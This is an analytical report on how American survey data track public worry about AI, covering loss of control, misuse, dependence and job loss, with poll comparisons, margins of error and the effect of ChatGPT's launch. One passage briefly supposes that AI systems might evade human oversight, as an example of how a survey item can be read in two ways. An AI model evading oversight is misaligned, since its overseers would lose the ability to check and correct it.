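# How public worry about AI has shifted between loss of control, misuse and dependence

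## What are the three fears, and how do surveys measure them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks people normally do, such as recognising speech, writing text or making decisions. Pollsters were already asking the public about AI before November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and made the technology a common topic of conversation. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% of US adults feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

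A figure like that doesn't show what people are worried about. Someone who expects humans to lose control of machines, someone whose father sent money to a cloned voice and someone whose daughter no longer writes her own essays can all give the same answer, but they would want different things from government. A law that requires companies to prove they can switch their systems off does nothing for the family that lost money to fraud, and a tougher fraud law does nothing about the essays. Predicting which policies worried people will support therefore requires knowing which of these worries they have.

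### Sorting worries by what causes the harm

Framing is the way someone describes a danger, and the cause of the harm is the part of the description that matters most for policy. Most dangers pollsters ask about have one of three causes: the AI itself, people using it, or people relying on it.

Fear of losing control is the worry that AI will escape human direction or oversight, with human extinction as the extreme case. The polling firm YouGov measures fear of the extreme case by asking Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *AI* (2026), conducted from 31 March to 2 April, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned.

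Fear of misuse is the worry that people, companies or governments will use AI to do harm, for example through fraud, weapons or surveillance. The same survey listed 15 possible results of AI. Respondents worried most about "the spread of misleading video and audio deep fakes", meaning fabricated recordings that pass for real ones, with 63% very concerned.

Fear of dependence is the worry that relying on AI will weaken people's skills, judgement, creativity or relationships. This harm can arise even when nobody intends it and the software does what its users ask. Pew Research Center (2025), an American research organisation, asked 5,023 adults whether AI would make people better or worse at several things. Half expected it to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to improve that ability. For solving problems, 38% expected AI to make people worse and 29%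 expected it to make them better.

Some survey items do not fit neatly under one fear. YouGov's list includes "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", which came second in April 2026 with 57% very concerned. Oversight could decline because AI systems evade it, which would be a loss of control, or because a bank or hospital finds it convenient to let software decide and its staff stop checking, which is closer to dependence. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) includes a similarly ambiguous item, on "people finding accurate information online". In that survey, 27% of respondents thought AI was hurting more than helping, 33% thought the reverse and 40% were unsure. Harm could come from a chatbot that invents a court case or from a propagandist who floods a website with fakes, but only the second is misuse.

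This report sorts each survey question by the cause its wording names or plainly implies, not by what respondents probably had in mind. Deepfakes and propaganda imply a person who makes them, so they count as misuse. Items whose wording fits two causes, or none, stay out of all three groups and keep their own names. These include human oversight, which is closest to fear of losing control, and false information when the question blames nobody. The rule therefore excludes the second most worrying item on YouGov's list. The remaining items can still be read in more than one way. For example, one respondent might answer the extinction question while picturing a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and another while picturing a machine that resists being switched off. The question counts as fear of losing control because its wording makes AI the cause and mentions no person.

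Job loss is a fourth worry, separate from loss of control, misuse and dependence. When an employer replaces a clerk with software, the software is under control, the employer is acting legally, and the clerk is as skilled as before, but nobody is paying for those skills. This worry is large and growing. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

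General questions about AI concern also pick up worries about jobs, so the total can rise when none of the three fears has changed. Answers about job loss also depend heavily on whether the pollster asks about the country or the respondent. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the total number of American jobs, but only 36% of those in work were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay.

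### Snapshots, repeated surveys and panels

A one-off survey can measure how worried people are at the time, but not whether worry is rising or falling. Most polling on AI is of this kind, and long-run comparable data are rare, as Our World in Data points out in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). A repeated survey, which asks a new sample the same question each time, can show how worry changes in the public as a whole, but not which people changed their minds. If the worried share rises by 14 points, perhaps 14% of people became worried and nobody else changed, or perhaps 30% became worried while 16% stopped worrying. Only a panel survey, which interviews the same people more than once, can distinguish between these cases.

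Pollsters also use "panel" for a standing pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. Pew's pool is the American Trends Panel, about 10,000 adults. Many of the same people answer Pew's AI questions from one year to the next, but Pew's published yearly series compares only the totals, so it is best read as a repeated survey. People who keep answering questions about AI may start paying more attention to it, a risk Pew calls "panel conditioning". Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* reports that most studies, including one of Pew's own, find no serious damage to the data.

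How pollsters recruit respondents matters more. Pew mails invitations to a random selection of American home addresses, and nobody can volunteer. Its surveys are therefore probability samples, in which nearly every adult has some chance of selection. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and gives more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, so that the sample matches the country on age, sex, race, education, past vote and a few other traits. Weighting can correct only for differences that the pollster knows about and measures. People who sign up for online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, and that difference could skew a survey about AI if left uncorrected.

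Random selection has its own weakness, because people can still decline. Pew Research Center (2023) reports a response rate of 3% for its summer 2023 survey, after accounting for everyone who refused the first invitation or later dropped out. Pew also has to weight its data. Its advantage is that it chooses whom to invite, though this advantage is smaller than the phrase "random sample" might suggest.

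### Four pollsters

Four organisations supply most of the US survey data. Pew has asked US adults its question about concern and excitement once a year since 2021, with recent samples ranging from roughly 3,500 to 11,000 people. Pew's parent body and main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts, a charity (Pew Research Center, 2023).

YouGov, a commercial firm based in Britain, surveys about 1,100 adult US citizens at a time online and publishes the results itself. It has repeated its questions on the dangers of AI at irregular intervals, sometimes only months apart. It also runs polls with *The Economist*, including one that covers AI (YouGov, 2026).

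Gallup, an American polling company, runs several surveys relevant to AI. Every month it telephones a random sample of adults to ask about the state of the country. Once a year, Gallup and Bentley University survey attitudes to AI and business. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest round, in which 39% thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Gallup's quarterly survey of workers is far larger, with 23,717 respondents in February 2026, according to LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (2026).

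Unlike the other three, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has a policy agenda. According to its website, it regularly polls US voters through outside polling firms, and its director also runs a separate lobbying group. In a 2026 funding appeal, AIPI describes its mission as channelling public concern into "effective governance", with a focus on the risk of losing control of AI, and says it uses polls to show elected officials what voters prefer. It had raised about $2.3 million in twelve months, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund. Slingshot, the public relations firm that handled AIPI's launch, describes AIPI in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* as a think tank that aims to promote AI regulation, and says it offered the polls to reporters as exclusives.

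### Wording, worry and salience

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) favours regulation. That doesn't make its numbers false, but AIPI decides which options voters can choose between, and that decision can change the results a lot. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports AIPI's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. When the alternative was to allow a local data centre (a building full of the computers that run AI) under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban it. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards.

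Support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings in the same survey. The 78% came from a question with two options: requiring safety measures, explicitly including ones to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, or leaving all responsibility with users. The second option seems unlikely to attract much support. AIPI deserves credit for publishing the whole range, but 59% is the safer figure to quote.

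Wording does not always affect results so much. In 2023 YouGov repeated its extinction question after removing earlier questions about a proposed pause in AI development, which might have primed people to worry, and making it clearer that respondents could reject the whole idea. The results were almost identical. But it is hard to know in advance which questions will give such stable results, and figures from different pollsters should not be combined into a single trend line. In June 2026 AIPI found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 18% were more excited about its growth. Later that month Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned and only 9% were more excited, while 37% chose Pew's "equally concerned and excited" option. The difference between the two polls is not evidence that excitement halved that month.

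These are all prompted questions, in which the pollster names the danger and supplies the possible answers. An open-ended question lets people reply in their own words, and researchers then sort the replies into categories. Prompting can draw out worries that people would never have raised themselves, while open-ended questions miss real worries that aren't foremost in their minds. The choice of format also determines whether a survey measures worry or salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues.

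People can say they are very concerned about an AI risk when asked about it, yet rarely name technology as the country's main problem. Each month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and records whatever people say, including more than one answer. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), the July survey, 28% named the government or poor leadership. Between January and July, the category for computers and technology reached 1% only in April and was too small to round up to 1% in the other six months. The April survey took place within two weeks of the YouGov survey in which 63% were very concerned about deepfakes. Some people who had AI in mind may have answered "jobs", but the category for unemployment never passed 3%.

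Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers an October survey by Chapman University in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. This gives a different impression from Gallup's result, but both can be right because Chapman asked what frightens people, while Gallup asked what the country's biggest problem is.

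### When is a change larger than chance?

A sample of 1,100 people will not match the country exactly, and the margin of error expresses how far off the luck of the draw is likely to put it. With a margin of 4 points at the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 out of 100 repeats of the same survey would land within 4 points of the true figure, as Pew Research Center explains in *5 key things to know about the margin of error in election polls*. That margin belongs to a single result. A change between two surveys has a larger one, because both ends of the comparison can be off. The two errors will sometimes add up and sometimes cancel, so for separate samples the margins combine as squares:

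margin on the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

In 2025, YouGov reported an increase in concern about extinction that was barely larger than the margin of error. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a March survey of 1,132 people, 37% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In late June, the share was 43% of 1,112 people (YouGov, 2025). Both surveys had margins of error of about 4 points, so the margin on the 6-point change is √(4² + 4²) = √32, or about 5.7 points. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, the unrounded rise could be nearer 5 points, which is within that margin. A reading of 45% in April 2026 makes it less likely that the June figure was a fluke, though March may still have been unusually low.

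Four of the dangers on YouGov's list also rose by 5 points each between March and June 2025, below the 5.7-point threshold. The four rises together may still mean something, but the same people answered all four items in each survey, so a sample with a few too many pessimists would push up every item at once. In April 2026, each respondent saw a random 10 of the 15 dangers, so only about 730 people answered each one. The margin of error for a single item was therefore about 4.7 points, compared with the 3.8 that YouGov gives for the whole sample.

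The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose after ChatGPT's launch, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). The two surveys had 11,004 and 11,201 respondents, each with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The margin on the change is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or about 2 points, and the 14-point rise was seven times that. Many panel members must have answered both surveys, which if anything makes the comparison more precise than the formula suggests.

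Surveys have sources of error besides sampling chance. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and puts the real uncertainty at roughly double the reported margin. Doubling is probably too harsh for surveys about AI, because election polls also have to guess who will vote. And if a pollster's samples always lean the same way, most of that error cancels when one wave is subtracted from the next. With doubled margins, YouGov's 6-point rise would fall well short of the 11 points needed, while Pew's 14 would still be more than three times the required 4.

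## What did ChatGPT's launch change, and did it last?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Pew's next survey opened twelve days later and found almost no change from the year before, which complicates the obvious explanation that ChatGPT caused the 14-point jump in Pew's figures. The jump came within about eight months of the launch.

Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel, and offers three answers. Pew Research Center (2026) lists every wave so far:

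| Fieldwork | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew surveyed 10,260 adults in 2021, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022), nearly as many as in each of its next two surveys. Its samples have since been smaller, with 5,023 adults in 2025 and 3,488 in 2026. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" rather than AI, and since mid-2024 it has conducted some interviews by telephone instead of online. Neither change affects the most important comparison here, between December 2022 and summer 2023, because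 Pew Research Center (2023) used the same wording both times and conducted both surveys entirely online.

Concern rose by one point in thirteen months and then by 14 points in under eight. That pattern is hard to explain as a steady drift that would have happened without the launch. The launch barely changed the headline figure in the first fortnight, perhaps because many people had not yet noticed it. Pew Research Center (2023) did record a three-point fall in the "more excited" answer that December, though the new wording may account for some of it.

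When concern did rise, the share of people answering "equally concerned and excited" fell ten points, and the share answering "more excited than concerned" fell five. As far as these totals can show, most people who became more concerned had previously had mixed feelings about AI.

### Worry before ChatGPT

Americans were wary of AI long before ChatGPT launched. In 1987 a polling firm, Cambridge Reports, asked what effect computers with artificial intelligence would have on society, and 39% expected more harm than good, 20% more good than harm, and 29% equal amounts. The share expecting more harm was 42% in Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which asked 1,005 adults the same question, and 41% in Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023), which asked another 805 in late January 2023. That share barely changed in about 35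 years, but the share expecting more good than harm fell to 11% in 2015 and 9% in 2023.

The question's wording may have helped keep the answers so stable. Monmouth asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". This wording treated AI as hypothetical, although by January 2023 60% of respondents had heard of products such as ChatGPT. Some of them may have pictured a future machine and answered much as people did in 2015, whatever they thought of ChatGPT.

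Answers to another Monmouth question did change. In 2015, 44% of respondents were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. By January 2023, 55% were, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16% to 25%. The polls' margins of error were 3.1 and 5.7 points, which combine to a margin of about 6.5 points for the change, so the 11-point rise is probably real. But the polls were nearly eight years apart, so nobody can tell whether worry grew before ChatGPT's launch or in the two months after it.

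Still, a majority already feared extinction from AI in January, before the public warnings that made headlines later in 2023. Those warnings may have strengthened the fear. The fear also didn't depend much on how closely people followed AI. In both years, Monmouth found similar levels of worry among people who had heard a lot about recent AI developments and people who had heard little or nothing.

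Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and reported in *General attitudes toward AI* (2019) that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Respondents were more pessimistic about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform the typical human at almost every economically relevant task. *High-level machine intelligence*, another chapter of the same study, reports that 34% expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who chose an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Just over a quarter expected them to do good.

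Yet the same respondents put AI near the bottom of a list of 15 global risks for the next ten years, on both likelihood and impact. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the average American may not have regarded AI as a serious global risk, or that people may have feared advanced AI but expected the harm to come later. The extinction answers support the second explanation, though only for a minority. But the median respondent also gave high-level machine intelligence a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. People who took that forecast seriously must have expected a long gap between its arrival and the harm, or had never compared the two answers.

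### Several causes, one jump

Several things could have moved opinion between Pew's December and August surveys. Millions of people tried ChatGPT. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

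On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the technology's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Jobs were also a concern. Hollywood's writers, for instance, went on strike on 2 May, partly over the use of AI to write scripts.

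If using the chatbot made people uneasy, concern should have risen most among users. If the warnings did, concern should have risen soon after each one, mainly among people who had heard about it. Weekly polls that put Pew's question to a new sample each time could have checked the timing. A panel survey that recorded each person's use of AI and exposure to the warnings could have shown whose concern changed. Pew's standing panel came closest to providing such data, but Pew published only the totals.

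The remaining evidence comes from a few surveys that happened to be well timed. It weighs slightly against the idea that using AI tools drove the 14-point rise in the share of adults who were mostly concerned about AI. In late January 2023, YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023) found that 6% of adults used AI tools very often and 17% somewhat often. Almost four months after the launch, Marist Poll's *Artificial Intelligence & ChatGPT* (2023) found that 62% had little or no knowledge of ChatGPT. The other 38% could account for the whole rise only if well over a third of them had become mostly concerned while everyone else's views stayed the same.

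Concern also rose among people who had heard less about AI. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the mostly concerned share rose 16 points, from 31% to 47%, among those who had heard a lot about AI, and 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard only a little. If first-hand experience had been the main cause, one would expect the larger rise among the people most familiar with AI.

Wider awareness doesn't explain the change either, at least not in a simple way. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI grew from 26% to 33%, but in December this group was less concerned than everyone else. Pew's figures imply that about 39% of people who had heard a little, and roughly 46% of those who had heard nothing, were mostly concerned that month. If opinion within each group had stayed the same, the spread of awareness would have lowered the national share who were mostly concerned by about a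 percentage point. Views changed at every level of awareness that Pew reported, including among people who paid AI little attention. Headlines and conversation could have reached these people more easily than a new app could, but this is an inference that Pew's figures cannot confirm.

The most useful survey on timing is Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023), for which Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults online from 25 to 27 April. The share who thought AI's positives outweighed its negatives had fallen from 48% in 2021 to 38%. Over the same period, the share who believed they often interacted with AI rose only from 32% to 34%, which again fits poorly with the theory that use caused the shift in opinion.

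The Stevens poll came days before the news about Hinton and a month before the extinction statement, so neither can have caused that drop. Its baseline is 2021, so it doesn't show when the drop began. If the two polls measured the same attitude, Pew's flat result in December 2022 suggests that most of the drop came between mid-December and late April. Possible causes in that period were growing use, GPT-4 and the pause letter. The extinction statement and the news about Hinton may then have worsened opinion further. It is nearly impossible to separate the effects of GPT-4 and the letter with surveys like these, because the two came eight days apart and the letter was a response to systems like GPT-4.

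### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, happened to ask a long list of detailed questions shortly before the launch. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which deals mainly with how people regard AI systems that might have feelings, first ran in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports a second wave, in which 1,169 adults answered the same questions in April and May 2023, with one minor change to the instructions. The team preregistered its plans and balanced the sample to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. However, it recruits through commercial online panels, so this is not a probability sample like Pew's.

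Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices across the two waves. With that many comparisons, four or five would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the team applied a stricter standard, and nine changes met it. Respondents felt more threatened by AI and reported seeing or reading more stories about it. They attributed more mental ability to existing systems, especially analytical thinking, and thought AI was more likely to become sentient within a hundred years. They also showed more moral concern for companion robots that resemble animals, a change that is difficult to connect with ChatGPT.

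The other 84 comparisons showed no reliable change. Most AIMS questions are about how people should treat sentient machines, so this stability is little evidence about fear, but it is some evidence that the launch did not overturn Americans' views of AI in general. The rise in perceived threat is consistent with the jump Pew found and with the Stevens result. Pauketat and colleagues say only that rapid progress in AI and greater media coverage of its risks may each have contributed to the rise. Fieldwork in April and May overlapped with the Hinton news, and with only two waves the team could not have separated the effects of different events.

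### Did the change last?

By Pew's measure, the change lasted. Concern was 52% in both summer 2023 and June 2026, and never fell below 50% in between. The margin of error for comparing the 2023 and 2026 surveys is about 2.3 points, so the dip to 50% in 2025 is too small to interpret. Concern moved in opposite directions among younger and older adults, but there is no sign that the public as a whole has become less concerned.

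Gallup's results look quite different. Its yearly question about harm and good also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of both.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% |

Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023) reports the first Gallup wave, which surveyed 5,458 adults from 8 to 15 May 2023. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports on 5,835 more a year later. Gallup draws both samples from a panel it recruits at random, and at these sample sizes the nine-point fall in "more harm than good" is much larger than chance would explain. Two-thirds of that fall went to "equal amounts", which rose from 50% to 56%, and the rest to "more good than harm", which rose from 10% to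 13%. By 2026, Gallup found, the two answers had dropped to 52% and 9%, close to where they started.

Pew's figure was still high in August 2023 and stayed there for three years, which a brief scare in May would not explain. Gallup's 2023 figure may still reflect a spike, since its interviews began a week after the news about Hinton. Gallup's series has no earlier reading, so its normal level before ChatGPT is unknown.

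The wording of the questions is a better explanation. Pew asks how people feel about AI's *increased* use, which invites them to think about where things are heading, while Gallup asks them to judge what AI does. Someone who has spent a year using a chatbot for recipes and cover letters might conclude that AI isn't doing much harm so far and still dislike how quickly it is spreading. That person would switch from "more harm" to "equal amounts" in Gallup's poll but give Pew the same answer as before.

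The gap between the two columns roughly estimates how many people are in this position. It was 12 points in 2023, then 20, 19 and 13. Subtracting one pollster's results from another's is risky, and the calculation assumes that nearly everyone who sees more harm than good is also mostly concerned. With those cautions, the numbers suggest that after 2023 perhaps one adult in twelve stopped thinking of AI as harmful on balance but kept worrying about it, and that a similar share came to see it as harmful on balance in 2026.

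Answers to Pew's question could also stay the same while concern falls, because it measures concern relative to excitement, and both may fade as the novelty wears off. Someone who was alarmed and a little thrilled in 2023, then mildly uneasy and rather bored in 2025, would be "more concerned than excited" both times. Gallup's question would be more likely to detect the change. But Gallup asks it as part of a study of business and society, so some respondents may be judging what companies do with AI rather than the technology as a whole. Putting both questions to the same people would test these explanations.

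Other polling also suggests that opinion hardened again in the past year. Quinnipiac University asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's own daily lives. The share expecting more harm has risen from 44% in the wave published as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to 55%, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Quinnipiac's levels are higher than Gallup's, as might be expected when the questions differ, but Quinnipiac's 11-point rise and Gallup's eight-point rise are unlikely both to be flukes. Pew recorded only a two-point rise over roughly the same period, so its poll alone would barely have shown the change.

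Gallup's low readings do not establish that Americans had relaxed about AI in 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a third wave of the AIMS survey, which covered 1,099 adults in November and December 2024. Among people with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. Each four-point rise is about as large as chance alone could produce, but the total eight-point rise is probably real. Support for a ban is not the same as worry, but it did not fall when Gallup's figure did.

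The same study gives a reason to be cautious about small changes in polls of volunteers. Alongside its usual sample, the team surveyed 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where volunteers take part in research for pay, using the site's "representative sample" option. The Prolific group had more experience with AI and saw less risk in it, and the difference in perceived risk remained after the team adjusted for demographics. Only 57% of the group supported the ban, nine points lower than in the usual sample during the same two months. The main series had moved eight points in three years.

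## What dangers do people name in their own words?

Pew has twice asked Americans to explain their worries about AI in their own words, first a year before ChatGPT's launch and again two and a half years after it. Fear of dependence appears to have grown most between the surveys. Whether fear of misuse grew at all depends on how one reads Pew's categories.

### Pew's two open-ended questions

In November 2021 Pew asked the 37% of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI for the main reason they felt that way. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) sorted the replies into categories, counting a reply more than once if it raised several points. Job loss came first, at 19%, while 16% mentioned surveillance, hacking or digital privacy and 12% feared losing human connection or human qualities. Eight percent thought AI would become too powerful or outsmart people,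 8% thought people would misuse it, and 7% thought people would rely on it too much.

In June 2025 Pew asked adults to rate AI's risks for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. Pew asked a random half of that group, 1,515 people, for their main reason. Of these, 27% named the erosion of human abilities and connections, 18% the effect on accurate information, 17% human control of AI, and 11% people using AI for bad purposes such as scams and hacking. Only 9% mentioned job loss (Pew Research Center, 2025).

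Because the two groups differ in size, their percentages are not directly comparable. Multiplying puts them on the same scale:

share of all adults = share of the group naming the danger × group's share of all adults

In 2021, the group made up 37% of adults, and 8% of the group thought AI would become too powerful, which is about 3% of all adults. In 2025, the group made up 57% of adults, and 17% of the group named control, which is about 10% of all adults.

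| Danger | 2021: group asked | 2021: all adults | 2025: group asked | 2025: all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control | 8% | 3% | 17% | 10% |
| Misuse | 8% | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Dependence | up to 19% | up to 7% | 27% | 15% |
| Job loss | 19% | 7% | 9% | 5% |

The 2021 figure for dependence is the sum of the shares who mentioned over-reliance and lost human connection, so it is an upper limit, because some people may have mentioned both. The table has no row for inaccurate information because Pew had no such category in 2021, and because many people who mentioned it blamed nobody in particular. About 10% of all adults mentioned it in 2025.

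### How much of the change is real?

Pew asked different people a different question and sorted their replies differently, and these differences are a larger problem than sampling error. With 1,515 people in the 2025 group, chance alone should move the converted figures by less than two points.

In 2021 Pew did not ask about the worries of the 45% who were equally concerned and excited. The 2025 group was broader, and included the 15% of adults who rated both the risks and the benefits of AI as high. The conversion treats everyone outside each group as having no worries, so it understates worry in both years, probably by more in 2021. A rough check is to treat the 2025 reasons as if they came only from the 50% of adults who were more concerned than excited that June. That would put control at 8.5%, misuse at 5.5% and dependence at 13.5%, all still well above the 2021 figures. But this assumes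 that the smaller group would have given the same mix of reasons, which nobody knows.

How answers are grouped matters more, especially for fear of losing control. Pew's 17% combines "AI taking over" (9%) with "no control over AI" (8%), and the second of these can mean several things. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* illustrates the combined category with a quote from a man in his sixties who thinks society will be too slow to regulate the technology. In 2021, Pew might well have put his answer in a separate category for lack of oversight and regulation, which 2% mentioned. "AI taking over" is the closest match to the 2021 fear that AI would become too powerful. Comparing only those two categories shows a rise from 3% to 5% of all adults, rather than to the 10% that the combined category gives. Nearly all of that smaller rise occurred because more people were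 worried, since worried people were about as likely to give this reason in 2025 (9%) as in 2021 (8%).

The apparent doubling in worries about misuse may not have happened. Pew counted hacking with privacy and surveillance in 2021, but with scams and other bad purposes in 2025. Adding the privacy categories to misuse in both years gives at most 9% of all adults in 2021 and at most 8% in 2025. But the 2025 replies about telling what is real include some about deepfakes, which this report counts as misuse. Adding that whole category would raise the 2025 maximum to 14%. Pew's published totals are therefore consistent with a fall, no change or a large rise.

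The evidence for a rise in worry about dependence is stronger. Excluding concerns about human connection, art and education, 7% of the group mentioned over-reliance in 2021, while 22% in 2025 thought AI makes people too dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Those shares equal about 3% and 13% of all adults. The difference seems too large for either the larger group or the changed categories to explain.

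The order of the questions might explain part of the change, though. In Pew's published list for 2025, the open-ended question comes shortly after one about whether using AI will make people worse at doing things on their own. Earlier still, Pew asked how much control respondents had over AI in their lives, and how important it was to be able to tell AI-made pictures, video and text from human work. The three most common types of reply to the open-ended question were about eroded abilities, accurate information and control. None of the earlier AI questions on the list mentioned jobs, and job loss fell to 9%. In 2021, the open-ended question came straight after the one about concern and excitement, before Pew had named any particular danger.

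Earlier questions had little effect on how people answered YouGov's prompted question about extinction, but answers to an open-ended question depend much more on what people happen to be thinking about.

In autumn 2025, Pew asked teenagers who expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years for their main reason. Of the 354 who answered, 34% named over-reliance or a loss of critical thinking or creativity, 25% named job loss, 7% thought AI was a threat and 6% thought people would misuse it (Pew Research Center, 2026). The group was small because only 26% of teenagers expected a negative effect on society, according to Courthouse News. Dependence was the most common answer, as it was among adults, which makes it less likely that question order explains the whole adult result. However, job loss was almost three times as common as among adults a few months earlier. Teenagers may worry more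 about finding work, or the phrase "over the next 20 years" may bring careers to mind more than "risks for society" does.

### Open answers in 2026

In February 2026, Change Research, an American polling firm, asked 1,741 voters to describe how they expected AI to change things in the next five years. The question didn't ask specifically about dangers, and some people replied with hopes for medicine. The firm's report, *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), found that roughly one in five of those who answered raised job loss and economic displacement, the most common theme by a wide margin. Misinformation and the difficulty of telling what is real came second, and the decline of human skills and critical thinking third. Dozens of respondents, disproportionately younger women, mentioned AI's use of water and energy.

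Change Research does not list loss of control among its themes. The question's five-year timeframe may have discouraged that answer from people who see a machine takeover as a distant prospect. Change Research does not explain how it sorted the replies and gives a number only for job loss, so its ranking is a rough guide and can't be used to measure a trend against Pew.

YouGov tried a longer format in the second half of April 2026, using an AI interviewer to question 1,184 Americans and 1,263 people in Britain. It first asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then chose follow-up questions based on their replies, up to a total of 12 questions per conversation. The software then grouped the answers into 13 themes for the American interviews and 14 for the British ones.

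Among the Americans, YouGov found that 29% talked about jobs, 21% about privacy and 20% about long-term existential risk, a theme that includes AI escaping human control. YouGov gives no percentage for misuse, but more people raised it than raised AI's effects on relationships and skills. Misuse came up in 32% of the British interviews, jobs in 31% and catastrophic risk, including loss of control, in 26%. Education and skills, a theme that covers over-reliance, came up in 27%, and human connection and mental wellbeing in 16%.

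Existential risk looks far more prominent in YouGov's interviews than in Pew's or Change Research's results, partly because of the format. Pew asked for one main reason, while a conversation of up to 12 questions leaves room for several worries. The 12 British themes with published percentages add up to 303%, or about three themes per person. The 20% of Americans who raised existential risk mentioned it almost six times each on average. YouGov takes this as a sign of how much it worried them, but the interviewer based its questions on earlier replies, so it could also have kept bringing them back to the subject.

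The themes also combine different kinds of reply. Both existential-risk themes include weapons, which this report would count as misuse when people use them. YouGov illustrates the American theme with a reply from someone who predicts that AI will change society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, but who doesn't mention loss of control. One British man worried in the same reply about criminals faking a child's voice and about losing control, and YouGov quotes him under misuse. The British education theme includes hopes for extra tuition as well as fears about passive minds, so its 27% doesn't measure how many people fear dependence.

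The interviewees also do not represent either country, as YouGov points out. They had agreed to chat with an AI about AI, and the most common theme in both countries was its usefulness in everyday tasks. Presumably few of them were people who avoid the technology, who made up a significant share of Change Research's respondents. The interviews are better evidence of how people combine their worries than of how many people hold each one.

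### Why prompted questions give a different ranking

Far more people express a worry when a pollster names it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51% were extremely or very concerned that using AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. That figure comes from the same June 2025 survey as Pew's open answers. The gap is even wider for privacy. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. The table compares these results with the converted figures from the open-ended question and adds the nearest prompted results for jobs and loss of control.

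| Danger | Named unprompted, June 2025 (all adults) | Prompted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence, laziness or thinking less | 13% | 51% highly concerned about people's abilities (June 2025) |
| Job loss | 5% | 64% expected fewer jobs (2024) |
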